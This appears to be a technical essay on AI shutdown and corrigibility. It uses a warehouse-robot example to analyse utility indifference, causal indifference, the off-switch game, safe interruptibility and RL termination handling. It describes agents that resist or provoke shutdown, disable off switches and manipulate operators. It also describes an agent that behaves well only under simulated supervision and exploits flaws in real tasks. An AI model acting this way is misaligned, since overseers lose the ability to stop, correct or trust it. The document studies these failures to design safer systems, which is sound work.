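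In the warehouse, a slow enough shutdown would remove the depleted robot's reason to provoke one, but it would also give the charged robot more reason to resist. Suppose the robot did no work while shutting down but still incurred its penalty for low charge. The depleted robot (c = 1.5) expects to lose 5 points over the rest of its shift. It would lose 4.5 in a three-step shutdown, so it would still gain half a point by provoking one. It would lose 6 in a four-step shutdown, so it would do better to keep working. The charged robot would lose 1.2 points over the same four steps, which would increase its reason to resist from 7 to 8.2.

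Goldstein and Robinson think their approach would be considerably easier to train than utility indifference, because nobody has to calculate the exact compensation. They concede that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to change its goal, since the change would make it less likely to shut down. Their approach also depends on the AI having no other final goal. A homeostatic robot under the exemption seeks shutdown when its battery is low and resists it when its battery is full, so an operator couldn't count on it to switch itself off if it became dangerous.

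## What will an indifferent agent still neglect?

If the compensation is exact, the warehouse robot gains nothing by seeking or avoiding shutdown. But the compensation also gives it no reason to avoid holding a crate above someone's head when the operator presses the switch, or to alert the operator to a problem that calls for shutdown.

### Planning as though no pause will come

If an agent receives the same fixed reward whenever some event happens, it behaves as if that event were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief and illustrate it with a coin. An agent that knows the coin is fair but gets a fixed reward whenever it lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails would bet the same way.

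Let Z be the event, P(Z) its probability, k the fixed reward and V(π) the reward the agent expects from policy π if Z doesn't happen. The agent's expected total is

P(Z) · k + (1 − P(Z)) · V(π)

If the agent can't change P(Z), its choices affect only V(π), so it picks the policy it would pick if it had ruled Z out. Designers can make use of this. In the concert example, humans check only 1% of guests, but if the robot's reward is zero for every guest they don't check, it acts as though they check everyone and gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

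The proof doesn't cover an operator's pause, because the robot can change how likely the pause is. But compensation has a similar effect. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent sees whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent with the same normal goal that is sure nobody will press it.

Suppose the charged robot (c = 0.3) earns an extra 0.1 points over the shift by carrying crates high on its forks. If someone switches it off, a crate carried high will fall, and the designer has set a 10-point penalty for that.

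| | Crates carried low | Crates carried high |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | 7 | 7.1 |
| Reward for shutdown alone | 0 | −10 |
| Compensation | 7 | 17.1 |
| Total at shutdown | 7 | 7.1 |

The compensation formula subtracts whatever the agent expects to receive for shutdown itself, so it cancels the penalty. The robot therefore carries its crates high no matter how large the penalty is.

The exempt robot does better here. The exemption cancels penalties for low charge and for stopping, but not for a falling crate. If there is a 50% chance that someone presses the switch, the exempt robot's expected score is 3.5 points for carrying crates low and −1.45 for carrying them high, so it carries them low.

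Neither design gives the robot a reason to save charge for a pause, for example to power its hazard lights. The exemption cancels the penalty for running low during the pause, and compensation fully offsets it.

The switch needs maintenance too. Tightening a loose contact might take one step of work, which is worth 1 point, and it matters only if somebody presses the switch, so a compensated robot leaves the contact loose. It wouldn't give up any points to break the switch, but it would remove the contact if it had a slightly better use for the metal. Soares and colleagues want an agent to repair its safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers when they are broken. An indifferent agent has no reason even to report the fault if doing so takes any effort.

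### Managing the news

The same assumption distorts the robot's choice about the shortcut, which earns 6 points but has a 40% chance of causing trouble that loses 23 points. The formula of Soares and colleagues calculates the shortcut's value only from shifts without a pause, so it leaves out any trouble that the operator catches.

Suppose the operator pauses the robot only when it is in trouble, and doesn't always notice.

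| Share of trouble the operator catches | Chance of trouble, given no pause | Value of the shortcut under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −3.2 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 6% | 4.6 |
| 100% | 0% | 6 |

The shortcut looks better to the robot when the operator is more attentive, although the robot gets into trouble there just as often. The robot takes the shortcut once the operator catches more than about 47% of these cases.

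Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent that builds an arm to press its own button after a losing coin toss is managing the news. It could do the same with a one-in-a-million gamble if it arranged to be shut down whenever it lost. If people tended to shut it down after events it counted as very good news, it would have a reason to change their behaviour.

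Holtman's compensating reward, which depends on the agent's state at the moment of the press, appears to avoid this problem. But it still offsets the penalty for the falling crate, and Soares and colleagues expect that kind of neglect to be harder to fix. They want the agent to pursue exactly its normal goal until someone presses the button, so it would put no effort into preparing to shut down. It is also unclear how much effort would be right, since an agent required to preserve its ability to shut down above all else might waste valuable resources checking it repeatedly.

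### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define what people need from an agent besides indifference. In their model, the agent acts, the human either requests shutdown or lets it continue, and the agent then decides whether to comply. The human's utility is separate from the agent's reward, and a utility of 0 is neutral. For example, a chatbot rewarded for keeping a user talking might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new chat window after the user does.

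They define three properties:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request for shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent has shut down. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside the model, so obedience also covers requests the human would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.
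- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

A human can be vigilant and still request shutdown too often. Someone who always requests it is vigilant without knowing anything about the agent.

Without caution, a requirement to keep shutdown safe, even a perfectly obedient robot could avoid ever having to stop. It could prop up an unstable shelf, so that switching it off would bring the shelf down, and a vigilant operator would then leave it running.

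An agent that is obedient and cautious, and that ensures the human is vigilant, gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human requests shutdown and the agent complies. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and because the agent is cautious, always stopping would give the human an expected utility of at least 0.

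Obedience and vigilance also protect people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt give the contrasting example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The user gets what they want, but only until they want the chatbot to follow their instructions.

Utility indifference ensures a slightly weaker version of the three properties, in which the agent obeys every request that people actually make. This requires a large enough penalty for ignoring a request, as well as four conditions that the warehouse robot could easily violate:

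| Condition | A way to violate it |
|---|---|
| The agent's best plan for a future without shutdown leaves the human vigilant | The robot turns off its status display to save power |
| The agent's best plan for a future without shutdown leaves it able to shut down | The robot leaves a loose contact in its switch |
| A request for shutdown is always possible but never certain | The operator stops every robot at noon |
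| Shutdown leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0, whatever the agent does | The robot carries crates above people's heads |

The first two conditions assume much of what the designer is trying to achieve. Compensation removes one motive for misleading the operator or disabling the switch, but the robot may still do either as a side effect of its work.

### An obedient agent that misleads

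Carey and Everitt give an example in which the human is equally likely to want the agent to continue or to stop. If the agent doesn't manipulate the human, they ask for what they want. If it does manipulate them, there is a 50% chance that they will fail to request shutdown when they want it. When the human lets the agent continue, it gets a reward of 1 for running, plus a small bonus γ if it manipulated them.

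An indifferent agent plans as though the human will let it continue. It therefore compares 1 + γ with 1 and manipulates the human. After that, it obeys whatever the human says.

| What the human wants | What the human requests | Chance | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Stop | Stop | 1/4 | 0 |
| Stop | Continue | 1/4 | −4 |

The human's expected utility is −1/4, so they would have done better to shut the agent down at the start. Carey and Everitt give the values −4 and −1/4, but the utility formula printed with their example doesn't produce an average of −1/4, so the table uses 1.5, which does. With the same figures, an agent that didn't manipulate the human would give them an expected utility of 0.75.

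The agent manipulates the human for the bonus, not to avoid shutdown. The bonus can be as small as the power the warehouse robot saves by turning off its status display. If this saves 0.01 points, continuing and shutdown are each worth 7.01 to the charged robot instead of 7. An operator who relied on the display might not notice a colleague in the robot's path, and the robot would then hit the colleague without having disobeyed any instruction.

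### Causal indifference

Causal indifference makes the agent prepare for both instructions without trying to influence which one it gets. Jessica Taylor describes the method and its flaws in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). She imagines a hidden mechanism that occasionally holds the shutdown button up or pushes it down, whatever anyone does to the button. The agent gets its normal utility only when the mechanism holds the button up, and its shutdown utility only when the mechanism pushes it down. The agent therefore gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, as with the similar device in Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual.

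The agent maximises

q · E[normal utility | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[shutdown utility | do(press)]

where the designer chooses q, the weight on continuing. With q = 0.5, the charged robot expects 3.5 points from carrying its crates low and −1.45 from carrying them high. It carries them high only if q is above about 0.99, and as q approaches 1 the method turns into a form of utility indifference. With q = 0.5, the robot also spends a step tightening the loose contact if the penalty for failing to shut down is more than 1 point.

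Taylor notes that the agent would also gather resources and put off important decisions until it saw whether the button was down, because it wouldn't yet know which goal to pursue.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can fully ensure all three of their properties. This still requires the agent's best plan to be cautious and to leave the human vigilant. But causal indifference only requires the agent to have some way of staying obedient, whereas utility indifference requires every plan the agent might favour to leave it able to shut down.

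Causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the human informed. In the manipulation example, it leads to the same behaviour as utility indifference. The agent gains γ if the instruction is to continue and loses nothing if it is to stop. The agent treats the instruction as independent of what the human knows, so it sees no value in telling the human about a danger.

Taylor's own two objections also come from the agent's disregard for what people do to the button. One is that the agent will accept bad bets. Suppose someone offers the robot a bet in which it wins 2 points if it is still running after the operator pushes the switch and loses 1 point if it isn't. With q = 0.5, the robot values the bet at +0.5 points and accepts, although in practice it will nearly always lose.

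The other is that the agent may try to prevent people from stopping it without the button. When the mechanism holds the button up, people who can't press it may try something more drastic, such as bombs in Taylor's example. In the warehouse, the operator might disconnect the battery. The robot cares about precisely the cases where the button is held up, so it has a reason to keep the operator away from the battery or persuade them not to touch it. Taylor considers it brittle and unrealistic to tell people never to use other means. The robot would also have a reason to interfere with any separate way to cut the power, which the warehouse needs for emergencies.

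### Deferring out of uncertainty

Another approach is to give the agent an incentive to seek human instructions. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose a delivery has an 80% chance of being worth 7 points to the operator and a 20% chance of being worth −20, because someone may be in the aisle. The operator knows which value is correct.

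| Robot's choice | Expected utility for the operator |
|---|---|
| Make the delivery | 1.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the operator decide | 5.6 |

The robot does best by deferring to a perfectly rational operator, because the operator stops only the bad deliveries. If U is the utility of the plan and shutdown is worth 0, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which can't be less than the value of going ahead without deferring, E[U], or of shutting down, 0.

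Because the operator's decision is now worth an extra 4 points, the robot has a reason to do what an indifferent robot neglects. It would use a step to tighten the contact in its switch, and it would leave the status display on if the operator needed the display to make the right decision.

This reasoning doesn't work for the homeostatic warehouse robot, because its reward depends only on crates and battery charge. For it to work, the designer would have to make the operator's utility the robot's goal and treat charge as a means of serving it.

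Deference also depends on how much the robot trusts the operator's judgement. Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth 4.64 points, still much more than the 1.6 for delivering without asking. But if the robot becomes 98% sure that the delivery is good, delivering is worth 6.46 and deferring only 6.13, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Carey and Everitt cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that such agents may ignore instructions from less rational people.

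Overriding the operator is reasonable if the robot's 98% is accurate, but the robot's prior, its initial probabilities, may be wrong. A robot that sees no chance of a person in the aisle expects to gain nothing by deferring, even to a perfect operator. It would ignore the instruction exactly when its own error made the instruction necessary.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a related objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an agent designed to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would be unsure how to satisfy people, so it would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would have no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal, so it would still resist being turned off when people wanted it to stop drugging them.

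An agent that serves human preferences may also manipulate people if it thinks it can correct for the effects. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent can earn the human an extra point whenever it keeps running, but doing so scrambles the human's request. If the agent knows how the scrambling works, it can decode the request and leave the human better off, but if it has the wrong model of the scrambling, it never chooses what the human wants.

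Carey and Everitt propose making obedience, vigilance and caution explicit constraints on an agent that otherwise maximises its reward. This works whenever some policy satisfies all three, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could tell the agent to maximise it instead.

They suggest several approximations. To help the human stay vigilant, the agent could explain the consequences of its plans, or other AI systems could debate them. A preference for small or reversible effects could make the agent more cautious. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because their guarantee holds only if the human is certain to be vigilant. For the warehouse robot, simple engineering could help: a status display it can't turn off, a limit on how high it can carry crates, and a switch that staff test every morning.

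## Does the exemption survive training?

The exemption affects a robot that learns by trial and error only through its rewards, which the training program turns into estimates of how much each situation and action is worth. What the robot learns about being switched off therefore depends on the reward rule and on how the program records the moment when someone presses the switch. With the same exemption, one program can teach the robot to avoid being switched off and another can teach it to be indifferent.

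### Ended or cut short

Many programs update their estimates after every step by moving the old estimate part of the way towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the situation the robot has reached. At the end of an episode no further reward can follow, so the target is the last reward alone.

Suppose an operator switches off the charged robot (c = 0.3) at the start of its shift, when continuing is worth 7 points. The exemption makes the reward at that moment 0. If the program records the shutdown as the end of an episode, the target is 0. This is the plain exemption, and the robot learns that being switched off loses it 7 points. If the program records the shutdown as an interruption of a shift that could have continued, it adds the estimated value of the interrupted situation. The target is then 7, and the robot learns that it lost nothing. This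 has the same effect as the compensation in utility indifference, although nobody has programmed any compensation. For the depleted robot (c = 1.5), the two targets are 0 and −5.

The difference soon changes the robot's route. If the operator switches it off on half of its trips past the office, the first program assigns that route a value of 3.5. A detour that avoids the operator but wastes one step has a value of 6, so the robot takes the detour. The second program assigns the route past the office a value of 7, so the robot keeps using it.

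Researchers call the two kinds of ending termination and truncation. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the distinction for training episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. Engineers often use such limits only to give the agent more varied practice, and the task itself has no deadline. The target should then be

target = r, if the task itself ended the episode
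target = r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at time limits

where r is the reward, s′ the situation reached and v(s′) its estimated value. In one test, an agent moved around a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, and each episode lasted three steps. When the program treated the time limit as a termination, the agent always headed for the closer goal. When the program treated it as a truncation, the agent learned to head for the goal worth 50. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million.

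Pardo and colleagues say that the second rule suits any early ending that the environment did not cause, which would include a human pause. The end of the warehouse robot's shift is different because it is part of the task, and so is a flat battery. The program therefore has to tell several endings apart:

| What happens to the charged robot | Recorded as | Target |
|---|---|---|
| It finishes the last step of its shift | Termination | 0.7 |
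| Its battery runs flat | Termination | −20 |
| An operator stops it at the start of its shift (exemption) | Termination | 0 |
| An operator stops it at the start of its shift (compensation) | Truncation | 7 |

The robot also has to observe how much of its shift is left, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks with a real deadline. Otherwise all ten steps look the same to it, and a program that averages the totals it has recorded will assign each step a value of 3.85. A reward of 3.85 is too small at the start of the shift and too large at the end.

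A designer may not notice which option the software uses. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, lists the handling of time limits among the factors that shape the final policy, and notes that researchers often overlook it or leave it undocumented. Newer tools make the distinction explicit. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast training routines, uses a value of zero after a termination and requires a separately supplied value after a truncation. The program can't take that value from the next entry in its memory, because that entry belongs to the next episode. In the warehouse, this mistake could credit a depleted robot with the fresh, fully worked shift that follows its pause. The robot would get 7 points instead of −5, a 12-point incentive to seek pauses.

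### Interruption as an override

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, approached the problem through the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Their example is also a warehouse robot, which can sort boxes inside or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. It often rains, and on half of the robot's trips outside somebody has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot learns that going out yields less reward than the designers intended, so it has more reason to stay inside.

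They propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's policy and leave the environment as it was. The robot keeps running and observing, but another policy, such as "stand still" or "back away from the edge", chooses its actions. To the learning algorithm, the robot appears to have chosen those actions itself. If π is the agent's own policy, the policy it actually follows is

θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π

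Here π_INT is the interruption policy and I is the chance, set by the designers, that the current situation calls for an interruption. If the signal is a button, I is 1 when someone has pressed it. The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits how often the override takes effect, so with θ = 0.9 the robot ignores one press in ten.

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during its training, it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. More exactly, suppose people have been interrupting the agent and now stop. Compare the value of continuing with the policy it has learned so far to the value of continuing with the best possible policy. For any interruption policy and any rule about when to interrupt, there must be some schedule for raising θ to 1 under which the gap between these values shrinks to zero as training goes on. A weaker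 version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

This definition makes the same assumption as utility indifference, so a safely interruptible robot may also carry crates above people's heads and leave its switch loose. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises the method as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected, which is also the effect of a truncated target.

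### One update of each kind

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on what its algorithm puts in the target. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. Its target uses the best action available in the next situation:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action the agent actually takes next:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including any interruptions.

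Suppose the charged robot does one step of work in the main aisle and earns 0.7. Working through its nine remaining steps is worth 6.3. If the operator overrides it for one step, it stands still, loses 0.3 for low charge and then works for eight steps. Standing still is therefore worth −0.3 + 5.6 = 5.3.

| | Value used for the next action | Target for entering the main aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6.3 (keep working) | 7 |
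| Sarsa | 5.3 (stand still) | 6 |

If the operator does this on half of the robot's trips, Sarsa's estimated value for the main aisle is 6.5. A detour that avoids the operator and loses 0.3 points is worth 6.7, so a robot trained with Sarsa takes the detour, while one trained with Q-learning stays in the main aisle.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, even in the weaker sense. In their counterexample, an agent earns 1 per step by moving back and forth between two places, or 0.9 per step by staying in the first. With γ = 0.5, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. Interruptions happen only in the second place, where they cancel the reward for that step. If they take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay in the first place, where it is never interrupted. A small change to Sarsa, which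 they call Safe Sarsa, computes the target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator forces a different one. In the warehouse example, Safe Sarsa's target would be 7 once the robot had learned to keep working.

With an override, the exemption is unnecessary and may do harm. Q-learning already assigns the loss of 0.3 to standing still. If the program cancels that penalty during pauses, the robot may learn that standing still carries no penalty. The depleted robot loses 0.5 at each step it works and 1.5 at each step it stands still. But if more than two-thirds of the steps it spends standing still are exempt pauses, its average recorded loss for standing still is less than 0.5. It will then learn to stand still when nobody has asked it to, unless its observations show whether a pause is in force.

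The proofs for both algorithms hold only in the limit of endless training and assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The robot must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, which it can't do if an operator always stops it in the same place, so θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. In one schedule that works, the robot takes a random action with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, and θ is set to 1 − 1/√n. After 100 visits, the robot explores 10% of the time and obeys 90% of presses, and after 10,000 visits, it explores 1% of the time and obeys 99%. An emergency stop that fails one time in ten would be unacceptable around people, so the robot would need a separate power cut during training, and the program would have to record each use of the power cut as a truncation.

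Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without estimating the value of each action. They also leave open scheduled interruptions, such as a pause at 2 a.m. every night, before which people would want the robot to put its crates down.

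### The off-switch test

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of the prediction in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent had to cross a small grid through a narrow corridor. One tile in the corridor had a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ended, after at most 100 steps. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 at every step, including while it was held. It could disable the interruption by taking a slightly longer route over a button.

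"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two algorithms, A2C (on-policy) and Rainbow (an off-policy descendant of Q-learning), for a million steps in 20 runs each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow did not. Their plotted results differed by only 4 points because the detour to the button is short. The agent still received the penalty of 1 per step while interrupted. In this case, Rainbow left the button alone because of its update rule, although a designer might expect that behavior to depend on the reward rule.

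To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow so that it assigned each reward to the action the agent took, as the theory requires, rather than the action it had proposed. They also switched off a standard feature that looks several steps ahead, because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy. An engineer who used Rainbow unmodified might therefore get a different result.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated the test on a smaller grid with four algorithms. Two were versions of Sarsa. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action the agent actually takes next, and "Virtual Sarsa" uses one drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Another, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours those that collect the most reward. They ran a second test from the 2017 set, in which an agent can drink whisky for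 a small reward but then moves mostly at random.

| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

Whether an agent leaves the switch alone depends on whether its update target accounts for changes that someone else makes to its actions. The on-policy/off-policy distinction does not predict the behaviour, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still leaves the switch alone. The Virtual Sarsa result is the least secure, because its runs fluctuated and it became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate.

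The last column is a problem for a homeostatic robot, which is meant to look after itself, because an algorithm that ignores an operator's override for this reason will also ignore damage that changes how the robot moves. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can treat overrides and damage differently by choosing which action to record. If the program selects "straight" but a worn motor makes the robot veer left, the program should record "straight" as the action and the veering as its consequence, so that the robot learns to protect its motor. If an operator stops the robot, the program should record "stand still" as the action. This builds the exemption's distinction between human and other causes into the learning algorithm, and it relies on the same signal of who caused the stop.

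Algorithms that maximise total reward directly may find less obvious ways around supervision. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before allowing a real task, and aborted the task if the policy exploited a flaw in the simulated reward. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both and was repeatedly caught, which made the flaw obvious. A robot trained with an evolution strategy under the plain exemption would gain 7 points from any similar trick that kept it running.

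The most recent version of the off-switch test is Hudson's shutdown experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Agents with the transformed goal mostly behaved as intended, while the alternatives rarely did. The grid had a second tile for unapproved shutdown signals, which the agent was supposed to disable. Hudson used actor-critic agents, the family that includes A2C, so the failure of ordinary training agrees with the result from 2017. The transformed goal resembles a truncated target in that it rewards the agent with a prediction of what it would have earned without the shutdown.

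### Situations that nobody follows to the end

Truncation credits the agent with its current estimate of the reward it would have received without the shutdown, so it works as compensation only if that estimate is right. Only episodes that aren't cut short can correct the estimate, and the correction can be slow.

Suppose the true value is 7, the program starts with an estimate of 0, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target. Without interruptions, the error halves about every 7 visits. If an operator stops the robot on 95% of its visits, halving the error takes about 138 visits. The robot therefore starts training effectively under the plain exemption, and after 138 visits it still receives only about half the correct compensation.

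Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions, and advise starting episodes from widely varied situations. Orseau and Armstrong's θ helps by making some presses fail, and the real refusals in Hudson's training serve the same purpose. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an alternative that needs no failed presses. When someone interrupts the agent, the system feeds it simulated observations and rewards, so that its task seems to continue. The agent can then learn from a simulated end to the shift, though for a homeostatic robot the simulation would have to model battery drain and charging accurately.

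A designer can detect this problem by counting how many visits to each commonly interrupted situation ran on to the end of the shift. Where the count is low, the compensating reward is mostly guesswork. The designer can also train several copies of the value estimate from different random starting points and compare them at each pause. If one copy values the interrupted shift at 2 and another at 9, the estimate isn't yet reliable enough to set the reward. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, since all the copies may share the same mistake.

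### Pauses that come when things go badly

Operators tend to stop robots when something is about to go wrong, so the shifts that run to the end are mostly the ones that went well.

Suppose the charged robot enters an aisle where 20% of the loads are loose. The operator can see which ones, but the robot can't. The rest of the shift is worth 7 if the load is secure and −13 if it is loose, because a loose load falls. The aisle is therefore worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 13 = 3. If the operator stops the robot whenever a load is loose, only secure loads are carried to the end, and the program's estimate settles at 7. The robot will then prefer this aisle to a safer one worth 5. Deleting every interrupted shift from the training data would still leave the estimate at 7. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

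Soares and colleagues' formula overvalued the shortcut for the same reason. Holtman's version avoids that error in principle, but a learned estimate can bring it back if the robot can't observe what made the operator press the switch.

Statisticians call this a missing-data problem. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how to estimate a policy's value from records that break off early. They prove that the usual estimate, which uses only the observed steps, converges to the true value if the chance of breaking off depends only on what has been recorded. The estimate can be biased if that chance also depends on the unseen outcome. In hospital data on sepsis, for example, a patient's record may stop early because the patient is recovering and leaves intensive care.

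In a simulation, records were more likely to break off after a high reward, so the usual estimate was too low, the opposite of the warehouse case:

| Number of records | Average error, usual estimate | Average error, reweighted estimate | Share of the usual estimate's 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.598 | −0.016 | 90% |
| 1,000 | −0.614 | −0.023 | 82% |

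Doubling the data did nothing to reduce the bias, and it made the usual method more confident in a wrong answer.

The repair is to give more weight to the surviving records that were most likely to be interrupted. If the operator catches half of the loose loads, then out of 100 visits to the aisle, 80 secure loads and 10 loose ones reach the end of the shift. Their plain average is about 4.8. Counting each loose load twice, because its record had an even chance of surviving, brings the average back to 3. The method fails if the operator catches every loose load, because no records of loose loads are left to reweight. It also requires knowing how likely each interruption was. Wang and colleagues show that this is hard to learn when the cause of the interruption is hidden. They rely on an extra variable that is related to the missing outcome but doesn't directly affect whether the record is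 interrupted.

A designer can't tell from the recorded data alone which kind of interruption they are dealing with. It helps to measure how well the robot's observations predict the operator's presses. If they predict them poorly, the operator is either pressing at random or reacting to something the robot can't see, and a short note from the operator after each press would help tell the two apart. Giving the robot a sensor for whatever the operator noticed, such as a loose load, lets the program learn a separate value for that situation, as long as some of those shifts continue without a press.

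For a more direct check, the designer can rebuild a sample of interrupted shifts in a simulator, including what the operator saw, and let them run to the end, then compare the reward the robot would have collected with the program's estimate at the moment of the press. In the aisle with loose loads, the simulated endings would average −13 and the estimate would be 7.

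## Does the exemption hold in situations the agent was not trained on?

The exemption is a rule in the training program, and a warehouse robot may run without that program. Its trained policy reflects the exemption only as far as the robot learned it from the training episodes. In most of those episodes the robot does better by staying functional, and a human stops it in only a few. The robot may therefore learn to avoid stops in general, with an exception for the particular stops it met in training.

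### An exception learned from a few episodes

Suppose the robot trains for 10,000 shifts. In 500 of them, it stops because of a flat battery or a collision and loses 20 points. In another 50, an operator in a yellow vest presses the red button on its back, and the exemption cancels the penalty. The designer wants the robot to learn that human stops carry no penalty. But those 50 shifts fit equally well with a narrower rule that a stop carries no penalty only if someone in a yellow vest presses the red button. The two rules differ only when a human stops the robot in a new way, such as a manager using a phone or an electrician cutting its power.

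Let p be the weight the robot gives to the broader rule when it meets a new kind of human stop. Its expected loss is 20 × (1 − p) points from the survival penalty, plus the 7 points of work the charged robot (c = 0.3) would miss.

| Weight on the broader rule (p) | Advantage of preventing the stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 0 | 27 |

A neural network doesn't store such a number, but its estimate for an unfamiliar stop will probably fall between 0 and −20, depending on whether the situation looks more like a button press or a collision. In the last row, the robot resists as strongly as it would without the exemption. Compensation has the same weakness when the robot learns its effect from the same 50 shifts.

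*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves a theorem about an extreme case where the agent enters a new situation and can't get back to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or go to some other state and keep returning there. If shutdown is the best choice under one assignment of rewards, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the other state makes staying on better. The training episodes include neither state, so they are equally consistent with both assignments.

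Suppose the robot finds five new places where it could stay indefinitely, and all the rewards are positive. Shutdown can be its best choice only if shutdown has the highest reward of the six. If every ordering is equally likely, shutdown is the best choice at most one time in six.

The theorem assumes that the new shutdown has nothing in common with the old one. But the robot can carry over what it learned from the exemption if it recognises a phone command as the same kind of event as a button press. If it doesn't, it may instead apply what it learned from flat batteries and collisions, which would be worse than having learned nothing.

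### When a means becomes an end

A designer who adds a survival penalty is rewarding a means to an end. The warehouse owner wants crates moved, and the robot has to keep functioning to move them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Henrik Marklund and colleagues show that even a small reward for a means can ruin an agent's behaviour.

Their example has three states. In the common state the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to the instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which is worth M points, and from there it returns to the common state. The agent's score is its average reward per step.

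With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on takes an average of 102 steps to complete a cycle and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state averages −1, the worst possible score. Suppose the designer notices that the instrumental state leads to the goal and gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. Staying there now earns 5 points per step, while completing the cycle earns 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, so the agent stays and never goes on to the goal.

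Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V\*

Here r is the true reward, V\* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. They prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible score once M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example above, a β of just over 2% is enough.

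The mistake can easily arise when a program learns the reward function from human choices. Someone who prefers a robot with a full battery may be thinking of the deliveries it will make later, but common methods treat the preference as evidence about the reward at that moment. If people choose by value and the program learns from comparisons of single steps, it recovers the value function instead of the reward function.

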